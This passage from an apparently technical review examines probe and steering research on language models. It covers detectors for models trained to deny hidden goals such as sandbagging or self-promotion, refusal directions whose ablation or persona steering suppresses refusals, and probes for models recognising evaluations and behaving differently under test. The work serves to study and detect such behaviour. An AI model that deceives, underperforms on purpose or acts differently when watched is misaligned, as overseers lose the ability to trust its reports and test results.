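| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms in mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe performed well above chance for most models, but it typically missed more than half the lies when the team limited false alarms to 2%. Its median AUROC (0.908) was also no higher than that of self-report (0.913).

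The first model in the table provides the clearest evidence that a probe can respond to more than the words of a denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to promote the cloud company only when the system prompt said that the user was a business customer. It had no such goal with free-tier customers, so the same denial was true when made to them. At the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to business customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials.

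The poor result for mathematics is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which supports their explanation. But the test can't provide evidence against the probe if researchers can attribute every failure to a missing belief.

Cooney describes a related circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need a method that reveals its real belief, and that method is itself a lie detector. Tests can therefore include only lies that at least one method can detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a denial as a lie only when another model could recognise it as one from the written reasoning, though they removed that reasoning before applying the probe.

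Some checks don't depend on the model admitting anything. Cooney tested the models with a hidden assumption about the user's gender on tasks where gender matters only indirectly. In one, the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen3.6 models used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of such cases. This makes it fairly well established that these two models hold the belief, yet the probe did much worse on them than self-report. Faulty labels are a less convincing explanation for the probe's poor performance here than they are for mathematics.

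### Does breadth replace a sharper definition?

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the variety of FIBS explains its good results by changing the number of families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. With 39,000 transcripts, the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena changed by at most 0.005. Adding transcripts, however, improved the probes all the way up to the full training set of about 153,000. Nineteen of the 28 families share the follow-up format, so the families may be less varied than they appear.

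Hopkins and colleagues also found little benefit from varied training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types used in training but only 0.70–0.75 on new ones, and combining more datasets didn't help. Detectors trained on a model's denials that it could do one task also worked when it denied being able to do another, but those trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The detectors had apparently learned the typical form of each setting.

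The two studies differ in their definitions as well as their results. FIBS has one fairly precise rule, while the data from Hopkins and colleagues combines false statements, unfaithful explanations, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, so a detector must detect several different things under one name. A model that gives an unfaithful explanation may not know why it chose its answer, so labelling the explanation a lie could be wrong. FIBS leaves out misleading truths and omissions, so its probes cover less of what people usually call deception.

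The definition probably contributed to the better transfer, but the studies also used different models, detectors and tests. A fair comparison would require training the same probe on equally large datasets that differ only in the definition of the label.

Even the narrower label may not correspond to a single direction. On held-out FIBS transcripts, linear probes on Qwen3.5 397B averaged an AUROC of 0.925. Small neural networks that read the same single token reached 0.956, so some of the information isn't available to a linear probe on one layer. But on SHADE-Arena, the probe types were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models.

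### Does the probed model have to write the examples?

Off-policy examples can teach a probe the wrong thing, but probes can also fail when trained with on-policy examples. For most of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, every FIBS transcript was off-policy, yet the probes worked on text that those models wrote. Hopkins and colleagues trained probes largely on lies from open models, partly to test whether off-policy data explained earlier failures. Their probes still transferred poorly.

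Natarajan and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. Their probes trained on off-policy statements did much worse than probes trained on each test's own replies. But the second group's training data also shared the test's situations, topics and prompt style, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

If one model writes most of the lies and another writes most of the honest replies, a detector can learn to recognise the author instead of the deception. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Their detectors, which read numerical representations of text to find deliberate underperformance, caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from several models, but only 2% when all the text came from the same model. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this problem by adding off-policy transcripts to the families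 that contained on-policy ones.

Giving every example the same reply doesn't remove all shortcuts either. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie only for the first group. Three judge models that read the conversations separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether another model could answer the question was a better predictor of the label, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The groups differed in difficulty, so a probe trained on such labels could learn to recognise easy questions rather than lies.

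To hold the instruction fixed, EleutherAI also built a direction using only cases where a model was told to lie. It subtracted the average activation when the model stayed honest from the average when it lied. Jayabahu's similar comparison had not produced a reliable lie detector. In EleutherAI's wider tests, each of five linear probes did well on some datasets but worse than chance on at least one other.

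None of these comparisons changes only who wrote the text. To do that, a researcher could take a model's own lies and honest answers, have another model rewrite them without changing what they assert, and train one probe on the originals and another on the rewrites. Testing both probes on new replies from the first model would show how much training on on-policy text helps.

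## Refusal: harmful requests and refused requests

A model may answer a harmful request, just as it may tell the truth when instructed to lie. But chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" usually apply to the same examples. Many researchers have built a direction from the "harmful" label and called it a refusal direction.

### The 2024 recipe

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from four published collections and 128 harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. They subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at every layer and at each token that the chat format inserts between the request and the reply. They kept the resulting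 direction that best controlled refusals on separate requests without disturbing other behaviour.

Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. The team chose among the candidate directions based on the models' behaviour, so the name "refusal direction" fits the selection method but not the labels on the examples.

With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have led the model to treat yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal, which the model then justified with its usual reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name describes only the direction's function, and that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger".

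### Four groups and one identity

Crossing the two labels gives four groups of requests, where B stands for benign:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | HR: declines to explain how to build a bomb | HA: writes a threatening letter |
| Harmless request | BR: declines to explain how to kill a frozen program | BA: explains how to bake a cake |

If a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, the 2024 recipe amounts to HR minus BA. Subtracting and adding the average for HA splits this contrast in two:

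$$\bar a_{HR} - \bar a_{BA} = (\bar a_{HR} - \bar a_{HA}) + (\bar a_{HA} - \bar a_{BA})$$

The first bracket compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, so it measures a difference in behaviour. The second compares harmful and harmless requests that the model answers, so it measures a difference in content, plus any nuisance differences such as alarming words.

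Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have only two axes, harm and readiness to refuse. HR lies at (1, 1), HA at (0.8, 0) and BA at (0, 0). The usual contrast, HR − BA, is (1, 1). It is the sum of a behavioural part, HR − HA = (0.2, 1), and a content part, HA − BA = (0.8, 0). Its cosine is 0.83 with the behavioural part and 0.71 with the content part, so a researcher could mistake it for either. The behavioural part still contains some harm because this imaginary model answers the milder harmful requests, so using only requests labelled "harmful" doesn't keep the degree of harm the same.

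The same contrast can also be split through BR, as (HR − BR) + (BR − BA). The two behavioural parts, HR − HA and BR − BA, are equal only if refusing shifts the activation in the same way for harmful and harmless requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, measured these directions in Gemma 2 9B, using the token just before the reply:

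| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| HR − BA (the usual contrast) and HR − HA | 0.47 |
| HR − BA (the usual contrast) and BR − BA | 0.10 |
| HR − HA and BR − BA | 0.28 |

Separate samples from the same groups gave cosines of 0.86 for HR − HA and 0.77 for BR − BA, so noise explains only a small part of the gap. Refusing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one seem to be largely different in this model, although the requests in the groups may also differ in other ways. The usual direction would be a poor tool for finding unnecessary refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) supports this, finding that refusals of harmful requests share a consistent direction, while the harmless requests that its model refused lie among those it answered.

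All four groups depend on someone deciding what counts as a refusal. Arditi's team searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Joad's team compared this method with a trained classifier on 401 replies that three people had labelled unanimously. Phrase matching gave the same label as the people for 90.0% of the replies, and the classifier did so for 96.3%. The three people disagreed on another 49 replies. In one, a user asks how to get rid of bed bugs, and the model says it can't give specific advice on pest control but offers general information.

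### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal after it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the four groups to find where in the prompt a model represents each property. They computed the centres of the two ordinary groups, HR and BA, and checked which centre each unusual group was closer to.

At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model would answer lay closer to HR, and harmless requests that it would refuse lay closer to BA. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the tokens that the chat format adds, the pattern reversed and the activations clustered by whether the model would answer or refuse.

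Zhao's team points out in a post about the work that the second result has another possible explanation. By the later token, the model might have misjudged some of the requests, so that the grouping still reflected harmfulness as the model represents it. The team therefore built a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one, and steered with both.

Either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't separate them. The team's solution was to describe a request and ask whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. A model that regards the request as harmful should now give the agreeable answer. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

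| The user wants to make | Without steering | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is the more informative one. With the refusal direction added, the model answered that making a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction represented "this is harmful", the model should still have answered "Certainly". The direction apparently promotes words of refusal whatever they mean in context.

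In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since a model that refuses would decline to answer. One of the paper's authors accepted that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may work by eliciting typical refusal words. The author expected that a model not limited to a fixed choice of answers would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". This leaves open whether models represent declining as a concept or only as a set of opening words.

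The steering evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it first seemed to reverse 23%, but in a rerun with matched steering strengths and random directions as a control, it reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe".

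Joad's measurements on Gemma also fit poorly with the account of the later token. If activations at that token were grouped mainly by behaviour, HR − BA and BR − BA should point in similar directions, but their cosine was 0.10. Zhao's team worked with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, so the models may differ, and the harmless requests that each model refuses may differ too.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get past a model's refusals lowered its refusal score but left its harmfulness score high. Training a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness score. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether its activation is nearer the harmful or the harmless cluster. On harmful requests that used persuasive arguments, it was 75% accurate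 with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

### How similar are the two directions?

The slides give a cosine of around 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions for Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it replies. In this model, the harm direction clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, with their averages about five standard deviations apart.

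In both cases the harm direction comes from the end of the request and the refusal direction from a later position, so a low cosine could reflect the change of position as well as the change of concept. Reblitz-Richardson also compared the two concepts at the same position in GPT-OSS-20B, after rescaling the axes to equal variance. Their cosine was 0.98 at the end of the request and 0.49 within the written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson considers the 0.98 close to a tautology, because the two sets of examples overlap heavily at that point. A researcher could therefore find harm and refusal almost unrelated or almost identical in the same model, depending on where they measure and which examples they use.

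*HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine also varies by layer in Llama 3.1 8B, peaking around layer 12 of 32 and falling through the late layers.

Reblitz-Richardson then tested what the decision to refuse depends on. He took pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements and replaced part of one request's activation with the corresponding part of the other's. The replaced part lay along either directions that separate moral from neutral texts or a single harm direction. The table shows how much of the full replacement's effect each partial replacement reproduced.

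| Model | Moral directions: effect on judgement | Moral directions: effect on refusal | Harm direction alone: effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 66% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 85% | 59% |

In OLMo, refusal depends on little more than a signal of harm, while moral judgements depend on much more. In Llama, refusal and moral judgements depend on the moral directions about equally. Consistent with this difference, erasing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but OLMo's only from 75% to 73%. Qwen falls in between, but 19 pairs were too few to place it. The only evidence for GPT-OSS is the cosines.

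These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so for this model "effect on refusal" means movement along the refusal direction more than actual refusals. The 95% interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal in OLMo, based on 42 pairs, included zero. If the differences are real, the same method can produce a direction tied to harm in one model and to broader moral content in another.

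### Refused against answered, with harm held fixed

The four-group identity suggests a simple improvement, using harmful requests on both sides. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALTSTEER* with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They sent harmful requests to each unmodified model and took the difference in means between those the model refused and those it answered (HR − HA).

They wanted to make refusals more useful, so they also needed a direction for how a model refuses. They gave the model the same harmful requests with two instructions. One asked for a one-sentence refusal followed by a reason and a safe alternative, and the other asked for only a one-sentence refusal. They took the difference between the averages and removed its component along the refusal direction. Because the model should refuse the same requests under both instructions, the examples differ mainly in the instruction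 and the planned style of the reply.

HR − HA still has weaknesses, because the harmful requests a model answers are not a random sample. They may be milder, less explicit or about different subjects than the ones it refuses, and the direction will include those differences. A researcher could reduce the problem by matching each refused request with an answered one of similar severity and topic.

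Kwon and colleagues use the average cosine between a request's activations and the refusal direction to decide when to intervene. In their comparison, this signal separated harmful requests from mathematics problems better than Latent Guard, which missed many of the harmful ones. However, the result doesn't show the value of holding harm fixed, because for this comparison they apparently built the signal from the usual contrast between malicious instructions and harmless Alpaca tasks. Mathematics problems are also easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

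### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a missing attachment or a question about the model's childhood. Joad and colleagues built directions from eleven sets of requests. Six covered safety or content policy: general harmful requests, a second set of safety concerns, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice. Two covered things the model can't do or be, and two covered requests that were incomplete or had no definite answer. The eleventh came from XSTest, the collection in which both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words.

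The team calls the eleventh direction "over-refusal", but the paper's appendix describes it as a contrast between XSTest's unsafe requests and its safe ones. That contrast would include no examples of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

Typical cosines between the eleven directions in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, with a wide range:

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
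| Hate speech and professional advice | 0.75 |
| Help with crimes and treating the model as a person | 0.41 |
| General harmful requests and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Sampling noise is not the reason for the low values. Directions from separate samples of the same kind had cosines of at least 0.95.

When the team steered Gemma strongly with each direction, Gemma refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. This left little room for the directions to differ, which limits what equal steering effects can prove. At lower strengths, the safety directions raised refusals faster than the others.

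The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered with the direction for "treating the model as a person" and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it has no feelings and can't act in the real world. A judge model sorted 25 refusals per direction by their main reason. The table gives the most common reason for five directions.

| Direction built from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
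|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | harm, 100% | harm, 80% | harm, 100% |
| Hate speech | harm, 72% | harm, 88% | harm, 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | limits of an AI, 100% | harm, 48% | harm, 64% |
| Unsupported requests | limits of an AI, 100% | unclear request, 40% | limits of an AI, 84% |
| Incomplete requests | unclear request, 76% | unclear request, 60% | no refusal, 60% |

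The pattern is clearest in Gemma. In the other two models, the direction for "treating the model as a person" mostly produced refusals that cited harm.

Different topics could also produce different directions. To test this, Joad's team rewrote the requests behind a direction to invite another kind of refusal while keeping the topic the same. They rebuilt the direction from the rewritten requests, steered Gemma with it, and counted how many of 50 replies gave the new reason for refusing. When they rewrote safety requests as capability requests, the count rose from 6 without steering to 26 with it. Two other rewrites of safety requests had no effect. Rewriting the three non-safety kinds as safety requests raised the count only from 26 to between 30 and 33.

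Those last increases look small because the unsteered model used for comparison already cites harm about half the time. The original directions for two of those kinds had produced refusals that cited the limits of an AI in 100% of cases, though on a different set of requests. Having 30 or more refusals out of 50 cite harm instead is a large change, so the kind of refusal affects the direction even when the topic stays the same.

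### One pool of harmless requests

Ten of the eleven directions subtract harmless requests from the same pool, which came from a collection called WildGuardMix. Whatever is peculiar about that pool is then part of all ten directions. Let $u_i$ and $u_j$ be the deviations of two kinds of refused request from a common centre, and $w$ the deviation of the harmless pool. If all three are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is:

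$$\cos(u_i - w,\; u_j - w) = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert u_i\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert u_j\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2}}$$

If the three deviations are equally long, this cosine is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Two unrelated kinds of refusal could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 just because they share a pool. The same effect probably raises the 0.47 between HR − BA and HR − HA, which share the refused harmful requests.

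The shared part may not be an artefact. The model answers the harmless requests and refuses the others, so $w$ may include the real difference between answering and refusing. But $w$ also includes the phrasing and subjects of WildGuardMix, and the design can't separate these from that difference.

In Joad's own figures, the similarity between refusal directions seems to depend on where the requests come from. The requests for four kinds of refusal unrelated to safety all come from a collection called CoCoNot. The direction for safety concerns, also from CoCoNot, has an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions for those four kinds. The direction for general harmful requests, from WildGuardMix, averages only 0.24. Both directions represent harmful requests, but the CoCoNot one shares its collection's style with the other four, while subtracting the harmless pool cancels much of the WildGuardMix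 one's style. The two sets may also differ in the harms they cover, so style may not explain the whole difference.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, gave each kind of refusal its own controls instead of using a shared pool. They wrote 213 sets of four requests on the same template, such as "How can I find the phone number for …?" One request names something that doesn't exist, so the model should say it doesn't know. Another names a real but sensitive target, so the model should decline. Each of these two has a control, changed as little as possible, that the model can answer. The team kept a set only if all six models they studied behaved as intended on all four requests.

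The knowledge and safety directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, with 0.71 in Gemma 2 9B. In the same model, Joad's safety directions, excluding XSTest, had an average cosine of 0.47 with the four unrelated kinds. The similarity remained after the shared pool was removed, which is good evidence that different refusals have something in common. The 0.71 and 0.47 aren't fully comparable, because Son's team reports the layer with the highest cosine and Joad's team used one fixed layer.

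Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction. This adds no new evidence, because they define the common direction as the one halfway between the two. The component is therefore $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, which gives 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

Probes trained on safety refusals were 81–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Son's team concludes that the safety direction contains more of what the two kinds of refusal share. A knowledge probe can do well on its own examples by detecting names the model doesn't recognise, which doesn't help it detect refusals about real but sensitive targets.

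### Refusal and persona

Whether a model refuses also depends on the persona it adopts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examined a "compliant" persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It defined the persona direction as the difference in means between prompts that tell the model to be compliant and prompts that tell it the opposite. This direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not simply the reverse of the refusal direction, which would give a cosine close to −1.

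Steering towards the compliant persona lowered refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. But only 42% of Llama's replies were classified as real compliance, while 56% were incoherent or only partly harmful. Counting only refusals would not have distinguished between these two groups.

The paper argues that the persona acts after the model has computed its refusal and stops the model from expressing it. Its main evidence is that removing the persona component brought refusals in Llama back to 97%, while removing a random direction left them at 2%. But the researchers removed the component at the same layer where they had added the persona, so they mostly undid their own intervention. Removing the component two layers later is a better test, and it restored refusals to 86%. This shows that the added persona still affected refusals through that component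 after two more layers of computation.

Yuan, Guerard and Lepori (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that whether a model reveals harmful content also depends strongly on who it appears to be talking to, and that its activations can contain such content even when its reply is safe.

A "refused" label therefore depends on the request, the model and the situation. The same request can belong to HR under one system prompt and to HA under another. Researchers could hold harm exactly fixed by comparing a single request in a situation where the model refuses it with one where the model answers it. The persona would then become the nuisance variable, and they would need several personas on each side to keep it out of the refusal direction.

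## Evaluation awareness: thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Evaluation awareness is a model's sense that someone is testing it. Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in deployment (ordinary use after release). A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

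A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers look for signs of this in its activations. They usually contrast test-like prompts with deployment-like ones. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether it knew it was being evaluated. They filled in "Yes" in one copy of each question and "No" in the other, and took the difference in mean activations between the two sets. At the best layer, the resulting direction separated test prompts from real user requests in the Situational Awareness Dataset with an AUROC of 0.816.

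Two later studies used the same method to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that scores rose with model size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady trend in Qwen2.5, while scores in Gemma 2 fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. Both treat the score as a property of the model.

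### Six framings on each side

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the score depends on the prompts instead. Noël wrote six paragraphs that present a task as a test, for example as a benchmark or a trial watched by an oversight team. Six others present it as ordinary use, for example as a private chat. Combining every test framing with every deployment framing gives 36 wordings of the same contrast. The experiment had five steps:

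1. Put each of the twelve framings around the same task texts.
2. Run the prompts through four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and average the activations over the tokens of each prompt.
3. For each wording, take the difference in means between the test-framed and deployment-framed prompts at every layer.
4. Use each direction to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The model's score is the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer, so an inverted ranking of 0.3 counts as much as 0.7.
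5. Correlate the four models' scores with the logarithm of their size.

The table shows three wordings that share the oversight framing and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
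| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would report that awareness grows with size, while one who chose the last would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 wordings, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 wordings (though practically zero for one of them) and negative for 15.

Four points easily produce extreme correlations. In the last row, three of the models have almost the same score, and the smallest model alone accounts for the −0.82. Noël therefore checked whether the slopes came from chance variation in the test prompts by splitting the 400 prompts into halves 20 times. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which implies a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. Each wording's slope is fairly reproducible for these four models. But the check resampled only the prompts,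 not the models, so it can't show whether a wording that favours the larger Qwen2.5 models would also favour larger models elsewhere.

Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo 2 models. The correlations again varied in sign, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 in OLMo 2. But most wordings gave a positive correlation, 67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo 2, so researchers studying OLMo 2 would mostly have agreed that scores rise with size.

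### How far the directions agree

Noël also compared the directions themselves, in ten models from four families. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.375. The first figure is high largely because the task text mostly cancels, as the training facts did in the deception experiments, leaving the difference between two fixed paragraphs. Even a direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all the tasks.

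The framing paragraphs contain many of each prompt's tokens, so they could have dominated the averages. Using only the last token gave nearly the same result, with a cosine of 0.352 between wordings.

A cosine of 0.375 is still far above chance, so the directions share something. Noël attributes 27.3% of their variance to a part common to all wordings, 39.9% to the test framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If the directions are equally long and these parts are unrelated, the cosine between two directions is roughly the sum of the parts they share:

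| Framing the two wordings share | Expected cosine | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Test framing | 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.67 | 1 in 7 |
| Deployment framing | 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.59 | 1 in 7 |
| Neither | 0.27 | 5 in 7 |

The weighted average of these three values is 0.375, which matches the measured figure. Two researchers who each write both framings from scratch should therefore expect a cosine closer to 0.27.

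The part the directions share could represent the contrast between asserting supervision and denying it, rather than awareness of a test. In all three deployment framings in the first table, the model is told that nobody is grading, reviewing or watching it, while in the oversight framing it is told that supervisors are. A model can represent the contrast without believing either statement.

### More test prompts or more wordings

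Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement, to measure how much the score depends on the model. The method divides the variation in a score among the choices that produced it. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Much of the rest came from combinations of model and wording, because the ranking of the models changed with the wording.

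The same variances give a reliability coefficient. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a ranking of the models would hold up if another researcher chose the wordings and test prompts:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{M}{M+\dfrac{W}{k}+\dfrac{T}{n}+\dfrac{R}{k\,n}}$$

- $M$ is the variance between models after averaging over wordings and test prompts. This is what a comparison of models tries to measure.
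- $W$ is the variance that arises because some wordings favour some models. Averaging over $k$ wordings divides it by $k$.
- $T$ is the corresponding variance for test prompts. Noël grouped the prompts into blocks, and $n$ is the number of blocks.
- $R$ is the variance left over, which shrinks with both kinds of averaging.

A wording that raises every model's score equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

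With one wording and one sample of test prompts, which is the usual design, reliability was 0.018. An unlimited supply of test prompts would remove the last two terms but leave $W$ at full size, and reliability would rise only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If $M$ is set to 1, and the second limit assumes the four blocks of prompts in Noël's design, these figures imply that $W$ is about 46 and $T$ about 3.4:

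$$\frac{1}{1+46}\approx 0.021 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1+3.4/4}\approx 0.54$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.80, a common standard, would therefore take more test prompts as well as more wordings. Even with unlimited prompts, it would take nearly 200 wordings by this rough estimate. Noël recommends about nine wordings, but this assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102, whereas the same models' averages over the 36 wordings span only 0.023.

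Low reliability partly reflects which models are compared. If four closely related models are about equally aware of being tested, no instrument can rank them reliably. The magnitudes were different in the other two families, where differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2, with reliabilities of 0.067 and 0.263. For OLMo 2, the formula gives ten wordings for a reliability of 0.80, without any assumption about published scores. Still, in all three families, the combination of model and wording contributed more variance than the model did.

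Results also depend on details that published descriptions leave out. Noël wrote twelve versions of the procedure that all fit the published description but differed in, for example, which layers they searched and whether they cut long prompts. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, a change in line-ending characters reversed the sign of one main result.

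### Control tasks and shuffled labels

An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless probe would score. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this for probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Its control task gives every word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

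| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network can memorise almost any labelling.

The evaluation-awareness directions don't learn from the test prompts, so they have no chance to memorise them. Noël adapted the idea by removing the meaning from the direction instead. Using the contrastive questions that Manek had released, Noël randomly chose for each question whether to subtract the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation or the other way round:

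$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i=\pm 1 \text{ at random}$$

Shuffling the labels makes them meaningless but leaves the questions, the averaging and the search for the best layer unchanged. Noël computed 200 directions with shuffled labels for each of the four Qwen2.5 models in each of two prompt formats. Noël used both formats because Manek's code contained both, with no record of which one had produced the results. On average, the shuffled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, while shuffled directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. No model beat its shuffled average by two standard deviations in both formats, though one did so in the first and two others did so in the second.

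A meaningless direction can do this well partly because the score takes the best of 24 to 36 layers and counts a reversed ranking as equally good. Nguyen and colleagues had also tested a random direction, which reached an AUROC of only 0.517, but they used a single layer, and a fair baseline has to go through the same search over layers and ranking orders.

The prompts used to score the probes are also easy to tell apart. The "test" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are real requests, such as one for a lecture on a planning method. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" on one side and "write" and "me" on the other. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. A direction related to format could therefore score well on this dataset without representing a test. The classifier's score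 doesn't show that the probes count words, because the classifier learned from labelled prompts in this dataset and the probes didn't.

The harmful and harmless requests from Arditi's refusal study have the same weakness. Word counts again reached 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. Noël compared directions with their shuffled versions in eleven combinations of model and concept, covering evaluation awareness and refusal. The directions beat the shuffled average by two standard deviations in only three combinations. This test is hard to pass for refusal because scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room to exceed the baseline.

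Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the influence of format more directly. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then had another model rewrite the chat requests as benchmark items, for example with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

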